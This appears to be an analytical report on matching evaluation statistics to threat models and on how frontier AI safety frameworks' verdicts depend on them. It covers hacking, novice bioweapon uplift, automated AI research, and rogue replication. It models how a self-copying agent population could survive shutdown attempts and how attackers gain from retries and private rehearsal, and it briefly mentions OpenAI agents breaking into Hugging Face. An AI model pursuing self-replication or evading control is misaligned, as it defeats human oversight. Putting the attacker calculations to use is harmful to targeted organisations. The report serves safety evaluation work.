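Claw-Eval's scoring also gives a run zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, however much of the work it completes. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people with that surname. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three runs because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. That rule suits a company choosing an office assistant, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, a completed attack could count as a failure because the agent took a forbidden action along the way.

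## Matching the statistic to the threat model

After an evaluator decides which runs count as successes, the right statistic depends on how someone would use the agent to cause harm. An agent that succeeds on 5% of its tries is of little use to a spy who gets one try at a ministry's network, but it is very useful to a criminal who can try a thousand companies. Four questions distinguish most cases: how many tries are available, how serious a failure is, whether anyone can recognize a success, and how many steps must succeed in a row.

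### The number of tries

Rearranging the pass@k formula gives the success rate per try, s, that an agent needs for an even chance of at least one success in k tries:

s = 1 − 0.5^(1/k)

For an attacker to have a 50% chance of at least one success, the agent's success rate per try must be 50% if the attacker gets one try, 6.7% for ten, 0.69% for a hundred and 0.07% for a thousand (author's calculations, assuming independent tries). With ten times as many tries, an attacker can use an agent about a tenth as reliable. A developer that sets its threshold at a 50% success rate per try has in effect assumed that the attacker gets only one try.

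### The cost of a failure

Some failures cost only the price of the run, while others alert a defender who then shuts the attacker out. Suppose each try succeeds with probability s, ends the campaign with probability d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. Harmless failures change nothing, so the outcome depends on whether a success or an ending comes first:

chance of eventual success = s/(s + d)

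The table shows the result for three agents (author's calculations).

| Chance that a try ends the campaign | Agent with 5% success per try | Agent with 20% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 5% | 50% | 80% | 91% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 71% |

An attacker in the bottom left corner gains more by cutting the risk of discovery to 1% (83%) than by switching to an agent that succeeds half the time (71%).

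A failure can also cost money beyond the run, for example if the attacker has to replace an account. If a run costs c and succeeds with probability s, and each failure costs a further f, the expected cost per success is (c + (1 − s)f)/s. For the 5% agent at $10 a run, this is $200 if failures cost nothing extra and $19,200 if each one adds $1,000 (author's calculations).

### Recognizing a success

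Someone who picks one of k outputs at random succeeds with probability s, however large k is. Most people can do better than guess. Suppose a person generates outputs until one passes some check, which accepts good outputs with probability a and bad ones with probability b. The chance that the accepted output is good is:

as/(as + b(1 − s))

Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time and a check accepts 90% of its good outputs. An accepted output is good 91% of the time if the check also accepts 1% of bad outputs, 67% if it accepts 5%, and 17% if it accepts half (author's calculations). A person who accepts half of the bad outputs therefore gains little from unlimited retries.

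### Steps in a row

A sequence of n independent steps, each with success rate s, succeeds with probability s^n. If the agent gets r tries at each step, the formula becomes:

(1 − (1 − s)^r)^n

A ten-step task with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds 35% of the time, or 90% of the time if each step can be retried once. Retries matter even more in longer tasks (author's calculations).

| Tries allowed per step | 10 steps at 90% | 100 steps at 90% |
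|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 90% | 37% |
| 3 | 99% | 90% |

These retries work only if the agent notices that a step has failed and the failure doesn't end the attempt. If each try at a step succeeds 90% of the time and ends the attempt 5% of the time, the agent completes all ten steps at most 58% of the time, no matter how many retries it has (author's calculation).

### Crime against many targets

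Irregular describes criminals who can attack many systems, retry without much fear of punishment, and hide among the harmless traffic that defenders have to sift through. Money is then their main limit, so the natural statistic is pass@k at a k they can afford, or cost per success.

A real campaign in early 2026 fits this description. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), one person or a small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries in less than six weeks. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the work and write tools, and exploited weak login security rather than new flaws. AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest routes, and moved on to easier targets when defenses were good.

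This attacker usually aimed each new try at a new victim, which affects how an evaluator should calculate the statistic. Suppose an agent can always break into 2% of systems and never into the rest, and each try costs $1. Pass@1 and pass@100 are then both 2%, and the cost per success is infinite for 98% of the systems. But a criminal who tries each system once spends $50 per break-in on average (author's calculation). Pooling all the runs therefore gives the right cost for an attacker who doesn't care which system they break into, although it is misleading for any particular system.

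*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, supports the focus on cost. After studying more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, they argue that the main risk is that AI will sharply cut the cost of attack stages that used to be slow or require experts. They propose tracking a basket of typical attacks, as economists do with goods to measure inflation.

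The weakness of this match is that the test's mix of targets may not reflect real systems. The AWS attacker succeeded because many devices had poor security, and a handful of hacking challenges can't show what share of real systems are that weak. A test with mostly easy targets will make crime look cheaper than it is, and so will a test that lacks the monitoring live systems have.

A rough estimate is often enough, though. If the cost per success is $50 in the test but really $500, many criminals can still afford it. The error matters when the estimate is close to what attackers can afford, and the developer then needs data on real systems before relying on the estimate.

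Cheap AI labor also matters less if one expensive stage remains. If an attack has five stages that each cost $2,000 in human work, and AI makes four of them free, the attack still costs $2,000 (author's calculation). Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. Cost per success should cover the whole attack, including any human work.

### One guarded target

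A state-backed group that wants to enter one particular network faces different limits. Irregular notes that a failed attempt can bring political consequences, alert the defenders or close the route for good. The group therefore needs to succeed on the first try or within a few, which the formula s/(s + d) captures. For an even chance of eventual success, the agent must be at least as likely to succeed on a try as to fail in a way that ends the campaign.

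Most tests measure only s. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that simulated networks often have no defenders, so they can't show how often an attempt would end the campaign. Rodriguez and colleagues found that evaluations often neglect the skills that affect this risk, such as avoiding detection. Pass@1 from an undefended network therefore estimates s but not the chance that an attempt ends the campaign.

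Even when an attack allows only one live try, pass@1 can understate the danger if the attacker can prepare in private. Suppose each attempt at the private stage succeeds 1% of the time, and the live stage succeeds half the time. Pass@1 for the whole attack is 0.5%. An attacker who makes 500 private attempts and can tell which one worked is 99% likely to be ready for the live stage, so the real chance of success is about 50%, or 100 times the pass@1 figure (author's calculations).

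The objection holds for private work, but an attacker can't fully rehearse for a network they have never seen or for the reactions of the people guarding it. The evaluator can therefore score the stages separately, using pass@k for the private ones and success within a few tries for the live ones. Pass@1 on the whole attack is suitable only if the attacker has no chance to prepare.

A group may also be satisfied with getting into any one of several guarded targets. If it has a 20% chance of getting into each of ten targets, and the outcomes are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting into at least one (author's calculation).

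### Biological misuse by novices

A novice trying to make a pathogen gains less from retries than an intruder does, because the novice may only be able to find out which instructions are sound by testing them, which takes time and materials. The accuracy of a single answer is therefore more informative than pass@k. Even an accurate answer is useful only if the novice can act on it, so evaluators also run human uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who don't.

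*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models while attempting laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of producing a virus. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

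The result is partly explained by the models' errors, which were frequent on the task that required choosing specific materials. Novices with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it but asked for the correct ones about as often. Unlimited attempts did not make up for bad advice that the novices couldn't recognize.

The trial's verdict also depends on the choice of statistic, because an evaluator would see no benefit from AI in full completions alone but a modest one in the intermediate steps. With so few full completions, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on them runs from a 76% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, although its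 interval includes the possibility of no improvement.

Results on computer-based tasks were far more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to several AI models were 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who misuse AI could check one model's answers against another's, which seriously challenges the assumption that novices can't recognize a good answer.

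Cross-checking works only when the models are right fairly often and make different mistakes. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time. If each model is right 40% of the time and errors are independent, the vote is right only 35% of the time (author's calculations). In the study, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not reliably finding or keeping the best answers.

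People may get better at using AI, and both studies used models from 2025, so neither can rule out dangerous capabilities in a current model. Accuracy on written questions is a poor substitute for a laboratory trial, but an evaluator who can't repeat a trial for every model can use single-answer accuracy to decide which models need one.

### Agents that sustain themselves

Another threat is what METR calls rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires resources, keeps them and avoids being shut down, all without human help. This requires reliability over a long sequence of actions. If an agent has a 1% chance each day of making a fatal mistake, it has an even chance of lasting 69 days. Cutting the risk to 0.1% a day raises its chance of lasting six months from 16% to 83% (author's calculations).

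In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that such an agent would need to be very robust because police and fraud investigators would be working against it. Agents at the time could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

METR nevertheless based its verdict mainly on a 50% time horizon. This measure can reasonably rule the threat out, because an agent that can't do long tasks half the time can't do them reliably either. But it is poor evidence that the threat exists, since an agent could have a very long 50% horizon and still make an unrecoverable mistake every week. To show that the threat exists, an evaluator needs long, unbroken runs in which the agent can repair its own mistakes and only the unrecoverable ones count against it. Pass^k can't replace these runs because it measures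 repeated success at the same task.

Copying complicates the argument because a population of copies can persist even if no single copy is very reliable. Suppose that each day a copy of the agent has a 2% chance of setting up another copy and a 1% chance of being lost. On average, each copy lasts 100 days and sets up two others in that time. A population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of surviving indefinitely, and one that starts with ten has a 99.9% chance (author's calculations). In general, if copies succeed or fail independently, the population can persist whenever they multiply faster than they are lost.

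Real copies would probably not be independent, because they would share the same weaknesses and a defender who learned to find one could find the rest the same way. A single mistake or countermeasure could remove most of the population at once, which makes reliability important again. The objection still shows that an evaluator needs to know how quickly an agent could copy itself while people were trying to stop it, as well as how long one agent survives.

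### Automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research poses a different measurement problem because people can discard failed work and try again. The important quantity is throughput, the amount of useful research done in a given time, including the time people spend checking the AI's work.

Suppose a researcher gives each task to an agent, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the agent failed. If checking takes a fraction c of the time the task would take by hand, then:

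speedup = 1/(c + 1 − s)

The table ignores the agent's own running time and assumes that the check catches every failure (author's calculations).

| Agent's success rate | Checking takes 10% of the time | Checking takes 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 5 times | 9 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 50 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times |

When the success rate is low, the researcher spends most of their time redoing failures, but as it rises, checking becomes the limit. METR used similar reasoning in the same report to argue that a tenfold speedup would require almost full automation with very little oversight, because in at least some areas reviewing code in detail takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it.

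The 46% row uses a real figure from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase may not all reflect greater ability.

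Checking can take a lot of work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that after releasing a set of AI-generated mathematical results in October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others on the same day. OpenAI's researchers also complained of "AI slop" in their own work.

High-reliability time horizons help show which research tasks people could hand over with little checking. The best result from many attempts matters too, because some research can be tested quickly and automatically. If an agent proposes a hundred ways to make a program faster, a computer can time them all and keep the best, so the ninety-nine failures matter little.

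Gregory Lewis (2026) takes this point further in an Effective Altruism Forum essay, arguing that for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative and raising it is merely a bonus. On this view, an evaluator who insists on reliability could overlook the ability that matters most.

That is persuasive when a breakthrough is easy to recognize. But if testing each idea costs $1,000, finding a breakthrough costs $10 million on average when one idea in 10,000 works and $100,000 when one in 100 does (author's calculation). The success rate then determines who can afford to look. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out that success in such research is often not immediately clear, and that researchers have to test ideas and backtrack. Even identifying the best of a thousand results is therefore hard in such work.

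Evaluators can also try to measure throughput directly, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did with extensive access to the company's internal data. The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

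Direct measurement avoids converting success rates into research progress, but it has its own problems. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Throughput reveals an acceleration only after it has begun, so a developer that wants a warning still needs to test what its agents can do.

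### Adaptation, human help and later models

All five matches assume that the threat stays as the evaluator described it, but attackers can change their plans to suit the agent they have. An attacker who finds that an agent with a 5% success rate per attempt has only a 20% chance against a guarded network can use it on a thousand poorly guarded ones instead. The Frontier Model Forum recommends updating threat models regularly for this reason. A developer also needs to check a model against every threat its framework covers, because a reassuring result on one threat is weak evidence about the others.

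People can also make up for an agent's unreliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report on its researchers' use of agents, found that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps has a 35% chance of finishing the sequence alone, but a 74% chance if a person can rescue it from one failed step (author's calculation). Testing the agent alone is right for rogue replication, but it will understate most threats that involve a human attacker.

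The statistic that fits today's threat can also go out of date quickly, because when a model solves a task once in many tries, a later model often solves it most of the time. If time horizons kept doubling at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported, and the slope of the curve stayed as METR fitted it for Claude Opus 4.6, a success rate of 5% would become 17% after a year and 50% after about two years (author's calculations). Individual tasks won't follow an average curve closely, and some may remain unsolved.

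Pass@k is useful as an early warning even when the threat allows only one try. If an agent has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@50 of 90%, a developer could reasonably conclude that the current model is below the threshold for a single guarded target, and still start work on the safeguards its successor may need.

The table gives the statistic that best matches each threat and the likely error if its main assumption is wrong. In four of the five cases, the error makes the model look safer than it is.

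| Threat | Statistic | Main assumption | Direction of error if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime against many targets | Cost per success over a realistic mix of targets, or pass@k at an affordable k | Real systems are about as weak as the test systems | Overstates the danger if real systems have better defenses |
| One guarded target | Success on the first try or within a few, with defenders present | The attacker can't practice in private | Understates the danger if private practice makes the live attempt more likely to work |
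| Biological misuse by novices | Accuracy of a single answer, followed by human uplift trials | Novices can't tell good answers from bad ones | Understates the danger if they learn to check answers |
| Agents that sustain themselves | Reliability over long, unbroken sequences | Copies of an agent tend to fail together | Understates the danger if copies fail independently and multiply faster than they are lost |
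| Automated AI research | Throughput after checking, with high-reliability horizons and best results | People have to check most of the work | Understates the danger if automatic checks become good enough to replace them |

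## How verdicts under safety frameworks depend on the statistic

An evaluator can choose a statistic that suits each threat, but the choice affects a release only if the people who apply a safety framework use that statistic. The main frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words and mostly don't specify how to measure them.

### What the frameworks specify

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches High until it has strong safeguards. At Critical, it must also halt development until it specifies safeguards that are good enough for that level.

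In hacking, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. In the definition of Critical, "can" might mean that the model succeeds once in a thousand tries or nearly every time.

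The self-improvement threshold is more exact. One way for AI to reach Critical is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026 version) also describes its biological and chemical thresholds without numbers. Its threshold for automated AI research includes two numbers. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons probably related to automation.

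Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year multiplies effective computing power by 9, so a year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. The new pace has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.

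The wording requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, but only to find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels" in general terms, such as AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates. The company sets alert thresholds on its tests to warn it before a model reaches one of these levels. Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should define their own measurable risk tiers and add a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

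| Framework | Numbers in the thresholds | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Progress at five times the 2024 pace | A conservative upper bound if a model may be underperforming on purpose |
| Anthropic | Double the pace of progress, or replacement of staff at up to five times the cost | "Observe or expect" for the pace, "plausible" for the cause |
| Google DeepMind | None | Alert thresholds that give early warning |
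| EU code | None, because developers define the tiers | A safety margin of unstated size |

None of the four says how often an agent must succeed, how many attempts it gets, or how confident the developer must be.

### What developers report

Developers make these choices when they write system cards, the reports they publish with new models. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison found that OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking tests, while Anthropic used pass@30. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each challenge on each attempt would score 46% under pass@12 and 79% under pass@30 (author's calculations).

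A pass@12 score also leaves single-attempt performance very uncertain. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's scores on a set of hacking challenges as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If both are pass@12 scores, GPT-5's pass@1 could be anywhere from 2.6% to 27%, and the newer model's from 11% to 76%. The low figures apply if every challenge is equally hard, and the high figures if each model always solves some challenges and never solves the rest (author's calculations). The newer model is very probably better on single attempts too, but we can't be sure from these scores alone because the ranges overlap.

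OpenAI's system cards for its early reasoning models also scored some multiple-choice tests by majority vote over many answers. On a question with two options, if a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 31 answers would be correct about 87% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, that figure would be only 13% (author's calculations). Majority voting exaggerates small differences between models in this way. It is appropriate when the threat involves someone who can ask many times but can't check the answers.

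OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how scores change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before answering, instead of giving a single score. This lets readers see whether performance is still rising at the highest effort, but a verdict still requires choosing which point on the curve to compare with the threshold.

The same card shows that a difference between two models can appear under one scoring rule and disappear under another. In a test of whether agents overwrite a user's work, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the damage 83% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI counted only runs in which the agent also completed the task, both models scored 44%.

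OpenAI does state a significance level for one set of results, its forecasts of how often the model will break content rules. It treats a change from the previous model as real if the p-value is below 0.1, and it doesn't correct for testing several categories at once. With 12 independent categories and no real changes, this method would flag at least one change 72% of the time (author's calculation). That false-positive rate may be acceptable for finding problems to investigate, but the method would be a poor basis for deciding that a model had crossed a danger threshold.

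Outside testers add other statistics. Irregular counts the challenges a model has solved at least once, while AISI and NIST count how many of ten attempts end in a complete network takeover. Someone who wants to know whether a model is High or Critical in hacking may have to reconcile several statistics, none of which appear in OpenAI's framework.

### METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR explained its statistical choices unusually clearly in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It asked whether six more months of ordinary progress at OpenAI could produce AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast, or AI that can sustain itself outside human control.

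METR first checked that the model was on trend, with a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. It then projected a worst case for April 2026 of 13 hours 25 minutes, the 97.5th percentile of its forecasts. Because other reasonable methods would give different results, METR used 20 hours as its working bound.

An agent below that bound would fail more than half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer over 20 hours, such as writing an efficient program to play a complex form of tic-tac-toe perfectly. METR had two tasks of about that length ready. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each.

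METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would be about 3 hours 20 minutes for the worst-case projection (author's calculation). Agents would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR also pointed out that agents do worse in real work than in tests. Its study of experienced programmers using early-2025 tools found little or no gain in productivity, although the models of the time had 50% horizons of about an hour. METR concluded that the risk was low.

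The table compares the statistics METR could have used.

| Statistic | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Measured 80% horizon | 30 min |
| Measured 50% horizon | 2 h 42 min |
| Upper 95% limit on the 50% horizon | 5 h 50 min |
| Central projection for April 2026 (author's calculation) | about 5 to 9 h |
| 97.5th percentile of projections for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |

All of these horizons, and that of METR's composite agent, were below 20 hours, so the verdict didn't depend on the choice of statistic. The bound is the weaker part of the argument, because METR didn't say how long a horizon would be dangerous.

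Later measurements came close to the projection. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If OpenAI's horizons had doubled every four months from GPT-5.2's roughly 6 hours, they would have reached 12 hours in April (author's calculation). The projection was supposed to be a very unlikely worst case, but a competitor's model nearly reached it two months early. The comparison is rough, because the projection covered only OpenAI's models and METR enlarged its task suite in January.

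The upper limits of the confidence intervals passed 20 hours much sooner than the point estimates. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as METR's report, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval reached 66 hours. Both models' point estimates are well below 20 hours, but if METR had required the upper limit to stay below 20 hours, it couldn't have cleared either model, even without projecting further progress.

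In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey offered little evidence, partly because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, citing its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

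Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached a 27-hour horizon on METR's new tasks by November 2026. Evaluators can no longer use the 20-hour bound to clear a leading model, and nobody has shown what horizon on the new tasks corresponds to it.

### OpenAI's hacking ratings

In December 2025, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in hacking. Under that policy, the burden of proof is on showing that a model is safe. When OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, it said it was "treating" all of them as High, including Luna, the smallest. A lower test score would probably not have changed that rating unless it was low enough to rule out that level of ability.

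OpenAI decided that the models did not reach Critical. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and the mid-sized Terra could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

When no attempt succeeds, most of the statistics in this report agree. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are all zero, and the cost per success is infinite. Only partial credit or an upper confidence limit could have made the models look more dangerous. Partial credit would have put the score above zero, because the models built parts of exploits. The upper confidence limit would have depended on the number of attempts, falling from 14% after 20 failures to 1% after 300 (author's calculations).

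The choice of targets may affect the verdict more than the choice of statistic. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 28% of its attempts. If those simulated networks counted as hardened targets, the model would have carried out complete attacks on them, and the verdict would depend on whether "can" in the Critical threshold means sometimes or usually. If they don't count, neither figure is much evidence about whether the model meets that threshold.

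A month later, OpenAI reached a different verdict on a new model, Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, based on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The announcement contains no scores, numbers of attempts or statistics, so outsiders can't tell whether another statistic would have changed the verdict.

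OpenAI's two verdicts use different standards of proof. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 did "not reach" Critical, but said it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra. Suppose a success rate of 10% on hardened targets counted as Critical, and a model failed all 20 of its attempts. An evaluator could say that the model had not been shown to reach Critical, but could not rule Critical out, because the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the model's success rate is 14%.

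Astra's results may well have been much stronger than GPT-5.6's. If so, both standards would separate the two models. Without the scores, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the standard.

OpenAI continued developing Astra but paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also monitored every use of Astra as an agent and planned tests with government agencies. If OpenAI had found that Astra had definitely reached Critical, it would have had to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

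Evidence from outside the tests can also matter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although OpenAI says Astra was not involved. One successful attack on a real company shows that such an attack is possible, even if the average test score is low.

### Anthropic's doubled pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress is a single number, and the estimates are almost exactly equal to it. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it has promised to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

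In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

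The public sentence gave which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, but not how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR's larger assessment, published the same day in November, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 than between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the figures in the table. The 1.7 comes from Mowshowitz, who reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included recent internal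 models.

| Estimate | Pace relative to baseline | Compared with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | below |
| Low end of METR's overall judgement | 1.3 | below |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | below |
| Lower 95% confidence limit | 1.5 | below |
| Earlier estimate without the recent internal models | 1.7 | below |
| Point estimate | 1.9 | just below |
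| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | at the threshold |
| Upper 95% confidence limit | 2.8 | above |
| Highest result from METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | above |
| High end of METR's overall judgement | 3 | above |

The lower limit is below 2, so Anthropic has not shown a doubling, but the upper limit is above 2, so it can't rule one out. The point estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2 to settle the matter. If the uncertainty above 1.9 follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2 (author's calculation).

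METR offered two explanations for the lower result with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of measure also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

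Three further choices affect the comparison with the threshold:

- **The baseline.** Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, while METR used the pace over a fixed period. If the fastest stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, 1.9 would become about 1.6 (author's calculation).
- **The period.** METR's 1.9 describes progress since October 2025 as a whole. If the pace rose steadily from 1 over that time, it would have reached 2.8 by the end (author's calculation).
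- **The cause.** METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Removing the other 20% would lower 1.9 to about 1.7 (author's calculation). Under Anthropic's wording this correction is unnecessary, because automation only has to be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

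Cotra's reading fits the policy's wording better, because Anthropic can cross the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If the pace is 1.9 and still rising, it is hard to say that Anthropic doesn't expect it to reach 2. Anthropic's best argument concerns the baseline, because the public can't check how METR's baseline compares with the fastest earlier stretch. The evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report could support either reading.

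The size of the acceleration also depends on whether one measures capabilities, algorithmic progress or labor. Cotra starts from capabilities improving twice as fast. That improvement comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithmic progress must have accelerated by more than a factor of two, perhaps up to three. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experimental compute matter equally and the supply of compute grows at its old rate, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a labor speedup of roughly tenfold.

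That would put Anthropic close to the tenfold speedup of researchers that METR treated as a danger level in 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra says. Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about twelvefold, but METR has found such reports hard to calibrate. Even a threefold pace would be well below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The same acceleration could therefore reach Anthropic's and METR's thresholds but fall well short of OpenAI's.

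### Which error costs more

A developer can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat a safe model as dangerous, or a dangerous model as safe. If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, treating it as dangerous has the lower expected cost when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when p is above 10%. With the 40% estimate for Anthropic, acting is better if a missed danger is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm (author's calculations).

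Each way of comparing an estimate with a threshold assumes something about how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. Treating a model as dangerous when its 95% upper limit crosses the threshold means acting on roughly a 5% chance of danger, which makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the point estimate treats the two errors as about equally bad. Waiting for the lower limit to cross makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger. These ratios are the author's calculations and treat confidence limits as rough probabilities.

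The table shows the three rules for an agent with 20 attempts and a threshold of 10% (author's calculations, using one-sided 95% limits).

| Successes | Lower limit | Observed rate | Upper limit | Rules that put the agent above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 14% | upper limit |
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% | 22% | upper limit |
| 3 | 4% | 15% | 34% | observed rate and upper limit |
| 6 | 14% | 30% | 51% | all three |

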